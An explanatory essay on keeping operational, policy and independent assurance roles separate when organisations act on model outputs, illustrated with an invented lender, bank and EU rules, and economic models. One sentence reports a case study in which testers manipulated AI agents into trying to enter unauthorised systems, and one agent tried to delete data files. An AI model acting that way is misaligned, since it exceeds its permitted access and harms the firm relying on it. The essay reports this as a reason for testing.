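# Separating operational, policy and independent assurance roles in organisations that use AI model outputs in decisions

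## The three roles and how they merge

Many organisations act on the outputs of models. A bank refuses a loan because of a credit score, or an employer interviews the applicants whom a program ranked highest. Whether the model uses decades-old statistics or recent AI, organisations commonly split the work into three roles. People in the operations role configure and run the model and process cases with it. People in the policy role decide which decisions the model may inform, how much weight it carries and what error is tolerable. People in the assurance role, who have no stake in the model's success, check afterwards whether its outputs, explanations and use were sound. The split takes extra money and time, which organisations accept mainly because people are poor judges of their own work.

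### One loan application

A hypothetical lender scores 10,000 personal loan applications a month and refuses those that score below 600. All its figures are made up.

An application gives the applicant's income and time in the current job, and the lender adds a credit bureau's file on existing debts. Before the application arrives, the operations staff have already chosen the configuration, which determines which version of the model runs, which fields it uses and what happens when a field is empty. The setting for empty fields can matter a good deal. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote in 2007 for its examiners of US banks, explains that when a card issuer does not report a credit limit, the scoring model might use the highest balance ever drawn instead. The applicant then seems to be using more of the available credit. If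 an applicant owes $1,800 on a card with a $5,000 limit and has never owed more than $2,000, the true rate of use is 36%, but the model calculates 90% when the limit is missing. The applicant then scores 588 instead of 615.

A score of 588 means little on its own because most scores only rank applicants by risk. The lender has to work out from its own past loans how often people at each score fail to repay. The policy role then picks the cut-off, the score at which the lender treats a case differently. The FDIC describes this as a balance between approvals and losses. Say the lender earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that defaults. If p is the share of borrowers who default, the lender breaks even when 300(1 − p) = 4,000p, so p is about 7%. If 5% of applicants scoring 600 to 619 would default and 10% of those scoring 580 to 599 would, then 600 is a sensible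 cut-off. Lending to 400 people in the lower band would earn $108,000 from the 360 who repay and lose $160,000 on the 40 who do not.

Refusing that band also means turning away 360 people a month who would have repaid. Whether that is acceptable can't be calculated from the loan book, so the people in the policy role have to decide. They also decide the model's scope, which is the decisions and cases for which the lender has approved its use. At this lender, the scope might include personal loans but not mortgages.

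Since 588 is below 600, the lender refuses the loan. Policy staff could have required a person to review scores near the cutoff, as some banks do. A review band from 580 to 619 would have sent the application to a loan officer, who might have noticed the empty field and approved the loan anyway. A human decision that departs from the model's output is called an override, and policy staff decide who may make one and on what grounds.

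The operations staff then send a refusal letter, which gives high use of available credit as the main reason. This is an after-the-fact explanation, an account of why a model gave an output, produced once the output exists. The explanation is accurate about the model, because the rate of credit use did lower the score, but that rate was wrong for this applicant.

Six months later, the assurance staff draw a sample of past cases. They compare the predicted default rates with the actual ones, rerun some applications with corrected inputs and check the letters against the files. Wrong refusals are the hardest errors to find, because the lender has no repayment records for people who never got a loan. To find the missing credit limit, a reviewer has to go back to the inputs. That takes access, enough time and a reviewer who has no reason to want a clean result.

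### The three lines model

Large firms, especially banks, often use the three lines model to describe the division of labour instead. The current version comes from a professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020). First-line roles deliver the product or service to clients and manage the risks that come with it. Second-line roles supply expertise on risk, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and gives it an independent view of the other two. The IIA stresses that the lines are roles, not departments, and it allows an organisation to blend the first two.

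This scheme overlaps with the split into operations, policy and assurance, but the two do not match. At the invented lender they might line up like this:

| Task | Role | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model, processing applications, sending letters | Operations | First |
| Setting the cut-off and the scope | Policy | Second |
| Validation: testing whether the model works as intended and where it fails | Assurance | Second |
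| Checking whether the validation was rigorous | Assurance | Third |

If one risk department both sets the cut-off and validates the model, policy and assurance have merged, even though an outsider would still count three lines. The IIA's December 2020 explainer, *The Three Lines Model*, describes second-line staff who monitor and assess as in effect doing third-line work, though perhaps with less independence. It counts them as part of management, "in the kitchen making sausages", when they also set limits or policy.

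Internal audit may not make up for a lenient validation. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank supervisors issued in April 2026, internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices for managing models are rigorous, and generally does not repeat the validation. So if the risk department is too lenient when it validates its own cut-off, quite possibly nobody will test the cut-off again.

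*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposal for organising the oversight of AI agents, divides the roles differently. It puts the person who writes the policy in the first line and the person who audits it in the second. Under this model, internal audit verifies that the two are separate. Policy work can therefore fall in either of the first two lines, so a line's number is weak evidence of whether a check is independent.

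### Four kinds of role collapse

Role collapse happens when two or more of the three roles merge, either on the organisation chart or only in practice. It takes at least four forms, and only the simplest is easy to see on a chart.

One person may hold two roles. Suppose the lender's head of credit risk set the cut-off at 600 on an estimate that 5% of the people just above it would default, and also signs the yearly validation. At 5%, a month's 400 loans in that band earn the lender $34,000. If the real rate turns out to be 10%, they lose $52,000, and the person who has to report the loss is the one who chose the cut-off. The IIA objects that a person cannot be responsible for something and also give an independent opinion of it. Internal auditors should also decline to give assurance on work they ran recently. But *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* lets one person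 write policy in one area and audit it in another if the organisation declares the arrangement, so the head of credit risk could reasonably review a fraud model that someone else oversees. This is useful for a small lender without the staff for a full split.

Sometimes different people hold the roles, but one drafts another's findings. An assurance reviewer at the lender samples 200 refusals and finds that 14 rested on a missing credit limit. The reviewer sends the draft to the operations manager for a fact check, which is reasonable because reviewers do get facts wrong. The manager replaces the sentence about the 14 refusals with a phrase about "opportunities to improve data completeness". The reviewer, who has three more reports due, signs it, so a finding that operations wrote about itself now carries an independent person's name. The same problem can arise in reverse when a reviewer drafts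 the new rule on missing fields and a year later has to judge whether the rule was any good. *Agentic Architecture* guards against this by giving its policy auditor no authority to draft.

A reviewer can also write every word and still depend on someone else for the facts. Suppose the lender's operations staff prepare the monthly data extract that assurance works from, and they drop every record with an empty field to keep it tidy. If 600 of the 10,000 applications lack a credit limit, the extract holds 9,400 records and none of them contains the error. An honest and fully independent reviewer will then correctly report that the extract is clean. For this reason, the IIA counts unfettered access to people, resources and data among the things that make an internal auditor independent. Policy staff have the same problem, because they set the cut-off using default rates that operations report.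 This is probably the hardest of the four forms to notice, because nobody involved has to do anything improper.

Finally, a supplier may fill all three roles. The lender buys a hosted model that comes with a recommended cut-off of 600, standard wording for the refusal letters and a yearly validation report. Its staff forward applications and post letters. Nobody at the lender chose the cut-off or weighed the loss of 360 good customers each month. Supervisors have long known about this problem. The FDIC notes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas and typically supply validation reports by independent parties instead. It says a bank can rely on these reports only if they disclose enough for it to judge the work. It also tells examiners to look closely at banks whose only evidence for a model is that others in the industry accept the vendor. The Federal Reserve likewise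 accepts in its guidance that a bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but still expects the bank to monitor how the model performs. That guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, although few buyers could build or inspect such systems themselves.

AI adds to the supplier problem because the check may itself be a model. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) also divides AI-assisted work into three roles, and concludes that organisations skip the auditor's role most often. A fresh session of the same AI system, prompted separately, will catch slips that the first session made by not rereading its output. But it shares the first session's training data and blind spots, so it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. A model from another provider is a better check, though it still relies on AI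 reasoning. The paper recommends testing the output against something that the assistant did not generate, such as real historical data or a calculation that someone has verified by hand. The lender has such data in its record of which borrowers repaid.

### How advice becomes the decision

The weight a score carries often changes without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that under the lender's written policy the score is advisory and a loan officer decides each refusal. An officer can agree with the score in one click, but has to fill in a 15-minute form to approve someone at 588. An officer with doubts about 40 refusals a month would need ten hours to act on all of them, and will probably act on only the worst few. After a year, officers agree with the score 99% of the time, and the policy staff may well take that figure as proof that the score is accurate.

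The lender has a good reason to use the form. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off and leaves management unable to tell whether the scoring works. Asking for reasons is fine, but asking only for overrides does harm. The lender could reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

Two easily confused terms describe what has happened at the lender. Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat a departure from the original rules as ordinary practice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. An officer who thinks the score is wrong but accepts it anyway to save 15 minutes does not have automation bias, so training that officer to be more sceptical would not help.

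Real workplaces have the same lopsided arrangement. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who used AI or automated systems in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director said that the AI recommendation had become the starting point, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." In finance, the systems approved or refused loans outright and staff had to explain the result to customers. Two branch managers recalled customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical events or natural disasters. They thought the refusals missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to say so in the system. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and not all staff consistently complied. A crew member at a chain said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection and then went back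 to doing as they liked.

The UK Home Office built the asymmetry into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends people for immigration enforcement action. Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation. According to a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International (2025), based on training materials it obtained through freedom of information requests, caseworkers must enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* adds that staff have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, that the tool only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true. The design makes rejecting a recommendation more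 work than accepting it, but only acceptance rates on cases where the tool was wrong would show whether caseworkers deferred to it.

Employers also seem to lose track of whether their tools are advising or deciding. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concludes that many are likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them, so the finding is a judgement about their processes and doesn't measure how common the practice is. The ICO's *Key findings*, from the same report, identifies the problem as most noticeable when candidates are rejected. One of its examples, a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 posts, shows why. At five minutes each, reading the 9,900 unsuccessful applications would take 825 hours. Employers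 who believed their tools only supported decisions had also not put in place the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

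## What the rules ask for and what organisations report

Bank supervisors set out who should check a model long before employers used AI to sort job applicants. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on validating models in 2000. In 2011 US supervisors generally expected banks to keep validators separate from the people who build and use a model. They dropped that expectation in April 2026, and two months later an international body of financial authorities called a similar separation essential. European law focuses more on whether a person really makes the decision than on who checks the model.

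### US bank guidance in 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, describes two main ways a model can do damage. The model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits. The remedy is effective challenge, critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. At the invented lender, a reviewer whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentives. Even without that bonus, the reviewer would have little influence if the head of credit risk could ignore the findings.

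The supervisors said that validators should generally be staff who are not responsible for developing or using the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers and users could do some of the validation work when they were best placed to, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The lender's developer could therefore rerun two years of old applications, and an independent reviewer would check the results and perhaps separately test the files with missing credit limits. The supervisors also expected banks to review every model at least once a year, and to validate bought models as well as their own.

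On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this document with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". They have dropped the general rule about developers and users, but by their definition effective challenge still requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. They also want banks to deal with conflicts of interest, such as clashing incentives between the groups that develop and validate models.

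| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No general rule, but effective challenge needs expertise, independence and standing |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and practical limits |
| Which banks | All that the two agencies supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
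| What counts as a model | Methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Complex methods of that kind, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change is smaller than it looks. In 2011 the supervisors already judged validation by whether objective, knowledgeable people had reviewed the model and whether the bank had acted on their findings. The difference is mainly in how a bank can defend validation by a model's own developers. SR 11-7 required it to point to an independent person who had reviewed the work, whereas SR 26-2 lets it argue that the work was rigorous enough and that its validators were objective despite their jobs.

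The new guidance also applies to fewer banks and sets no enforceable standards. It covers banks below the $30 billion mark only if they have significant exposure to model risk, for instance because they rely on many complex models. If the invented lender were a bank and approved all of its 120,000 applications a year at $10,000 each for three years, its loans would total at most $3.6 billion, far below that mark. The agencies will not criticise even a large bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

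The exclusion of generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 matters more as banks give these systems more work. The guidance covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and drafts a recommendation. For such tools, the Federal Reserve leaves the choice of controls to the bank's existing risk management. A written recommendation would also have fallen outside the older guidance's definition, which covered only methods with quantitative outputs, though the supervisors still wanted a rigorous control process for more qualitative methods.

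Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. In that case, sound practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The agencies set no deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary arrangement could last for years and come to seem normal. To avoid this, a bank could give each early approval an end date and have someone outside the business unit decide on any extension.

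The new guidance fits a wider preference for lighter supervision. Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. She was also working with regulators in other countries to put more emphasis on innovation.

### The case for each approach

The best argument for the 2011 rule is that a person with a stake in the result can bias a validation without being careless. Suppose the lender's head of credit risk expects 5% of borrowers scoring 600 to 619 to default. That would be 20 defaults out of a month's 400 loans, but 28 borrowers default. With 28 defaults, the lender loses $400 on the band rather than earning $34,000, so it matters whether the extra eight are bad luck or a sign that the estimate is wrong.

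Chance alone would give the number of defaults a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 28 defaults is 1.84 standard deviations above the expected number. A common statistical test checks for errors in either direction and has a threshold of 1.96, so the model passes. An equally common test checks only for too many defaults and has a threshold of 1.64, so the model fails. Both tests are rigorous and defensible. The head of credit risk has a reason to prefer the test that the model passes, perhaps without noticing it, and an outsider reading the report would see a properly conducted test.

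Reporting lines are also much easier to see than the rigour of a review. A board member who has never fitted a statistical model can still ask whether the person who signed the validation also chose the cut-off. To judge how rigorous the validation was, the board member would need another expert who was independent enough to answer candidly.

The case for SR 26-2 starts from the fact that a separate department can be useless. The lender's reviewer was independent but still passed a data extract that lacked every faulty record. A developer who knew how the extract worked might have caught the problem. If examiners give too much credit for separation, banks may focus on reporting lines and leave reviewers without the skills or data to find problems.

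Validators' time is also limited. If a bank has 200 models and five validators, who together have 1,100 working days a year, an equal split gives each model five and a half days. If 150 of the models matter little and need only half a day of monitoring each, the other 50 can have about 20 days each. SR 26-2 encourages this by letting banks sort models by materiality, which combines how much business depends on a model with what the model is for. SR 11-7 also took materiality into account, but called for a review of each model at least once a year.

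The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback for the change, but the guidance does not compare how well the two approaches catch errors. For models that decide who gets a loan, the 2011 rule still seems the better default, since its exception already let developers do the technical work they do best. The argument for flexibility is much stronger for the many models whose failure would do little harm.

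### The Financial Stability Board and NIST

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. One of its 12 practices, on accountability, uses the three lines model as an example.

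The draft is firmer on separation than the US guidance. The FSB calls it essential that audit, evaluation, risk management and testing stay "independent and functionally separate from development teams". It also wants the people doing this work to have enough power and skill to provide effective challenge. But its wording on separation is narrower than the 2011 US rule, which separated validators from a model's users as well as its developers. If a company buys an AI system and has no development team, its operations staff could write the prompts, choose the settings and test the results, and arguably still meet the FSB's wording. For bought AI, it would make more sense to separate the testers from whoever configures the system and whoever gains from its use.

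Other parts of the draft are more useful to such a company. The board and senior managers carry out the most important part of the policy role by setting limits on AI use, which might include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas. Firms also keep a record of each AI use that lists approved and prohibited applications, key assumptions, validation results and who is accountable. For generative AI, the record may include each version of the prompts, so that staff can return to an earlier configuration.

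An assurance reviewer can check the system against these records. Suppose a lender approved a language model to summarise loan applications, and an employee later added a line to the prompt asking for a recommendation. The approved scope is "summary only", and the prompt history shows the date of the change. Without both records, it would probably look to a reviewer as if the system had always given recommendations.

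The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one of the report's case studies, testers at a large life insurer found that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The case is a good reason for testing before use, but it does not show who should do the testing. The practices remain voluntary, and smaller firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

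Outside finance, many organisations turn to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is also voluntary and applies to any sector. NIST groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing includes writing down who is responsible for what. Mapping means setting out what a system is for and whom it could affect, measuring means testing it, and managing means acting on the results.

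NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who verify and validate models from those who build and use them. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This general advice is close to the 2011 bank rule. Both separate the people who check models from those who use them, which the FSB's wording does not. But an organisation can adopt the framework without following every suggestion, so readers learn little about who checks a company's models from a statement that it "uses the NIST framework".

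### What the EU AI Act asks of organisations that use AI

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use a high-risk system in line with the provider's instructions. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

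The requirements for "authority" and "support" are the hard ones to meet. The lender's loan officers have formal authority, but the 15-minute override form discourages them from using it. An organisation that gave its staff the right to disagree but no time to do so would struggle to show that it had supported them.

The Act is much less specific about how to divide the work. *Article 26* (activeMind.legal) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs, but the article does not require a separate person to check past decisions. The loan officer who uses the score could also be the overseer, and a company could comply without having anyone in the assurance role.

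The provider also has part of the policy role, because its instructions define how deployers may use the system. This is often sensible, since the provider knows most about how the system was built and where it fails. But it does not know the lender's customers or how many wrong refusals the lender will tolerate. If the instructions recommend a cut-off of 600, someone at the lender still needs to decide whether 600 is right for its applicants.

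These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, and the delay covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

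Organisations may need the extra time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes teams that treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight, and teams that have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but no written policy or approved decision. These are a practitioner's observations, with no count of how many teams do this. They fit the way the law works, though, because a chart that names the person responsible for oversight doesn't show whether that person is competent or has ever changed an outcome.

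### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

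When an organisation splits its work between a model and a person, which of them makes the decision? For example, a computer may produce a score and a bank employee may then refuse the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit reporting company (C-634/21).

A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data they considered wrong. SCHUFA gave the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. If that were right, Article 22 would not apply to the scoring.

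The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain that logic because it did not know it.

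The Court looked at what the lender did with the score. This matters for the division of roles because a contract or policy that calls the score "advisory" does not determine whether Article 22 applies. Suppose a lender buys scores from a credit bureau, and its loan officers refuse 3,960 of the 4,000 applicants who fall below the cut-off each month. The bureau might then be making automated decisions under Article 22, even if it has never seen a loan application and the lender's written policy reserves each decision for an officer. Normalisation at the lender can therefore change the bureau's legal position even if the bureau's own work stays the same.

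A refusal rate of 99% is strong evidence that officers rely on the score, but not quite proof, because they might have read each file and reached the same answer on their own. The Court did not name a percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so a regulator or court has to look at how the officers work. Useful evidence would include how long they spend on a file, what they read besides the score, and whether they ever depart from the score because of information the model could not have used.

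The ruling does not forbid scoring, and companies can still rely on the exceptions if they provide the safeguards. It concerned a score that one company passed to another. When the lender that refuses the loan also calculates the score, the question is simply whether the officer's involvement is meaningful enough that the decision is not solely automated.

### What organisations report

Survey questions are mostly about who is in charge of AI, which is easier to answer than whether anyone checks it well. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries online for *The state of AI*, published in March 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. On average, respondents said two leaders were in charge. The figures don't show whether one leader sets policy while another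 runs the systems, or whether each leaves the difficult questions to the other.

In the same survey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. The people doing the work carry out this review, so it belongs to the operations role. A company could review every output this way and still have nobody who looks afterwards for errors that the reviewers keep missing. McKinsey collected the answers in July 2024, when organisations used AI agents far less than they do now, and the shares may have changed a lot since.

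The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of these, 84% reported having a person accountable for their AI framework, but only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used. Another 46% said their understanding was partial, largely because they used models from outside suppliers. Many firms had therefore made someone accountable for systems that the firm did not fully understand. That person might be well placed to demand better information from a supplier, or might be accountable in name only.

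The FSB reports that some large international banks keep a central inventory of each AI system's purpose, scope, risk rating, responsible staff and approvals. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets. In more mature organisations, a reviewer may "certify" an AI agent for use within set boundaries, so that several business units can use it without repeated reviews. This depends on suitable boundaries, because an agent that is safe for summarising policies may be unsuitable for handling complaints. The FSB chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common these practices are.

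Answers like these are good evidence about job titles, formal structure and what managers believe happens, but weaker evidence about what happens in practice. For example, the employers who told the UK data protection regulator that their recruitment tools only supported decisions could have answered a survey honestly and still been wrong about who or what was making the decisions.

The wording of a survey question can also hide the fact that one person holds several roles. Suppose the head of credit risk at one lender owns the model, chose the cut-off and signs the validation, while at another lender three people do these jobs. The lenders would both answer yes if asked whether someone is accountable for the model, whether someone approved its use and whether someone validated it. A better question would be whether the person who validated the model would have lost anything if it had failed.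 A survey could also ask when a reviewer last forced a change to a model and what the change was.

Even good answers to these questions would not show that separating the roles improves decisions. McKinsey found that oversight by the chief executive was among the practices most closely correlated with a larger self-reported effect of generative AI on profits. Such oversight may help, but it is at least as plausible that chief executives pay more attention to AI where it is already making money, or that enthusiastic respondents answer both questions favourably. Profit is also a poor measure of assurance, since a careful reviewer may reduce it by stopping something that sells well.

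A lender could test whether its own separation of roles worked by planting 50 applications with missing credit limits among the real ones, without telling the reviewers. If a separate assurance team found 40 of them and a team within operations found 25, the lender would have some evidence that separation helped, provided that both teams had similar skills, time and access to the raw files.

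## Why splitting the roles should help, and what it costs

Separate reviewers should find more errors, mainly because they can look at evidence the operations staff overlooked and have less to lose by reporting what they find. Creating a separate team does not guarantee either benefit. Planting faulty applications would show whether the reviewers find more errors, but not why.

### Fresh evidence

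Suppose the invented lender makes 100 wrong decisions in a month, and its assurance reviewer catches 60% of errors when working from fresh evidence, such as payslips, credit bureau files and the unedited application data. Using fresh evidence for every case, the reviewer catches 60 errors and misses 40. If the reviewer is short of time and accepts the operations staff's account in half the cases, they catch none of those 50 errors, because the account repeats the original mistake. They catch 30 of the other 50, so they miss 70 in total.

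More skill wouldn't catch the 50 errors that nobody looked into, even if the reviewer never missed an error in fresh evidence. A second reviewer may not help either. If the second reviewer also works from fresh evidence and catches 60% of the 40 errors that the careful first reviewer left, 16 remain. But all 40 remain if the second only reads the first reviewer's report, even though two people have now signed it. The figure of 16 is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers' blind spots are unrelated, which is unlikely if both use the same AI tool.

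### Rewarding people for opposite answers

Looking for new evidence takes effort, and an organisation often can't see how hard someone looked. In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied when a decision-maker should rely on two people with opposed interests instead of one impartial investigator. Courts do this when they hear a lawyer for each side. They argue that an investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides looks no more productive than one who found nothing, because the evidence cancels out and leaves the decision where it was.

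Suppose the lender is deciding whether to raise its cut-off of 600, lower it or leave it alone. A search through past defaults might support raising it, and a search through refused applications might support lowering it. Each search takes $100 worth of the investigator's effort and has a 40% chance of finding convincing evidence. If both searches succeed, the lender leaves the cut-off alone. The lender can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus that depends on the decision.

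A single investigator gets the bonus whenever the cut-off changes. The chance of a change is 40% with one search and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, with both. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the investigator will do it only if the bonus is at least $100 / 0.08 = $1,250. The lender pays that bonus 48% of the time, at an average cost of $600.

Suppose the lender hires two advocates. One gets a bonus only if the cut-off rises, and the other only if it falls. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. An advocate who doesn't search never earns it, so a bonus of about $417 is enough to get each of them to search. Together the bonuses cost $200 on average, so the lender gets the same information for a third of the price.

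The difference is even greater if each search succeeds 60% of the time, because one search then gives a 60% chance of a change but two give only 48%. No bonus for changing the cut-off, however large, would persuade a single investigator to do both.

This argument supports a slightly different role from the usual assurance one, because an advocate has a stake in one answer. A neutral reviewer on a fixed salary has no reason to hide faults but also little reason to look for them. The lender could reward assurance staff for the faults they find, as long as someone else confirms that the faults matter. Otherwise, staff would probably report many trivial faults, such as spelling mistakes.

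The lender could instead pay for convincing evidence, whichever side it supports. In this example, paying $250 for each convincing finding would also cost $200 on average, and one investigator could do both searches. That weakens the case for advocates when the lender can recognise good evidence and pay for it directly. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, considers contracts that reward the information itself and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

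The advocates in these examples can hide evidence but can't forge it. Opposed incentives therefore help little if assurance staff have to work from an extract that operations staff prepared.

### Checking before and after harm

Reviewers may also find a fault and agree to keep quiet about it. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, modelled a firm that can take costly precautions against an accident. One check may take place before any accident and another afterwards. The firm can offer favours, such as cash or the promise of a future job, to whoever discovers that it skipped the precautions.

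If one person does both checks, the firm can spread the favour over every possible outcome, including an accident followed by a successful investigation. If a separate person investigates, that outcome exposes the deal, so the firm has to provide the whole favour through the remaining outcomes, and each payment must be larger. Hiriart and colleagues assume that large favours are disproportionately hard to arrange because they are easier to detect and harder to hide in a budget. This makes the deal less attractive, so the organisation can keep the first inspector honest with a smaller reward.

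At the lender, the check before harm is the validation before launch, and the check afterwards is the review of past decisions. Suppose the head of credit risk would give the reviewer up to $10,000 in favours to get a failing model through validation. A favour that costs *x* dollars is worth only *x* − *x*²/40,000 to the reviewer, so a $10,000 favour is worth $7,500. The lender must therefore make an honest report worth at least $7,500 to the reviewer, perhaps through better promotion prospects.

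The lender then hires a different person to review past decisions, who exposes such deals one time in five. The head of credit risk can now deliver the favour only in the other four cases, so a favour that averages $10,000 across all five must be $12,500 each time it is delivered. That is worth about $8,594 to the first reviewer, or $6,875 on average. The reward needed to keep the first reviewer honest therefore falls by $625, to $6,875. If the second person exposed half of the deals, it would fall to $5,000.

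These savings depend on the assumption about large favours. If every favour lost a quarter of its value, whatever its size, separation would save nothing. Separation also brings no gain in the model if the monitors are honest, because checking after an accident then wastes money when the firm has nothing left to fine. That doesn't apply to a lender, which can use a later review to correct bad refusals and improve its model.

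Hiriart and colleagues also assume that the two monitors don't collude with each other and, at first, that the firm expects the later monitor to be honest. When they let the firm try to bribe both, the later monitor also needs a reward for honesty. Separation is then better only if the first check is likely enough to take place.

This reasoning also applies within the assurance role. The person who validated a model before launch shouldn't be the only one to investigate its failures, and the later reviewer needs enough access to tell if the validation was dishonest. An internal auditor who only reads the validation report doesn't have that access. The same worry applies to an AI supplier that tests its own model before release and then investigates its customers' complaints.

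Governments have both separated and combined safety roles. Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated accidents. After heated concern about its independence, the government set up a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy announced that a single office would handle safety enforcement, which had been split between two, and Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this was wise. Hiriart and colleagues don't report what happened to safety afterwards in either case, so neither tests their theory.

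### How standards drift without bad faith

Honest people can also let a check fail. The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after an O-ring (a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint) failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a mistake and not the result of misconduct.

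According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and early press coverage led her to expect it at NASA. She drew on 122,000 pages of NASA material, 160 interviews done for the official inquiry, and interviews of her own. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, however, she found that no rules were broken.

The trouble with the O-rings began in the late 1970s. Engineers would find damage, work out the cause and fix it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one fix, which was to add a heat-resistant putty as a further sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, the latest damage looked tolerable, and the next formal review took it as the starting point. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that this went on until "accepting the failure was normal and routine for them." When engineers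 warned about the cold before Challenger's last flight, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that launching was unsafe.

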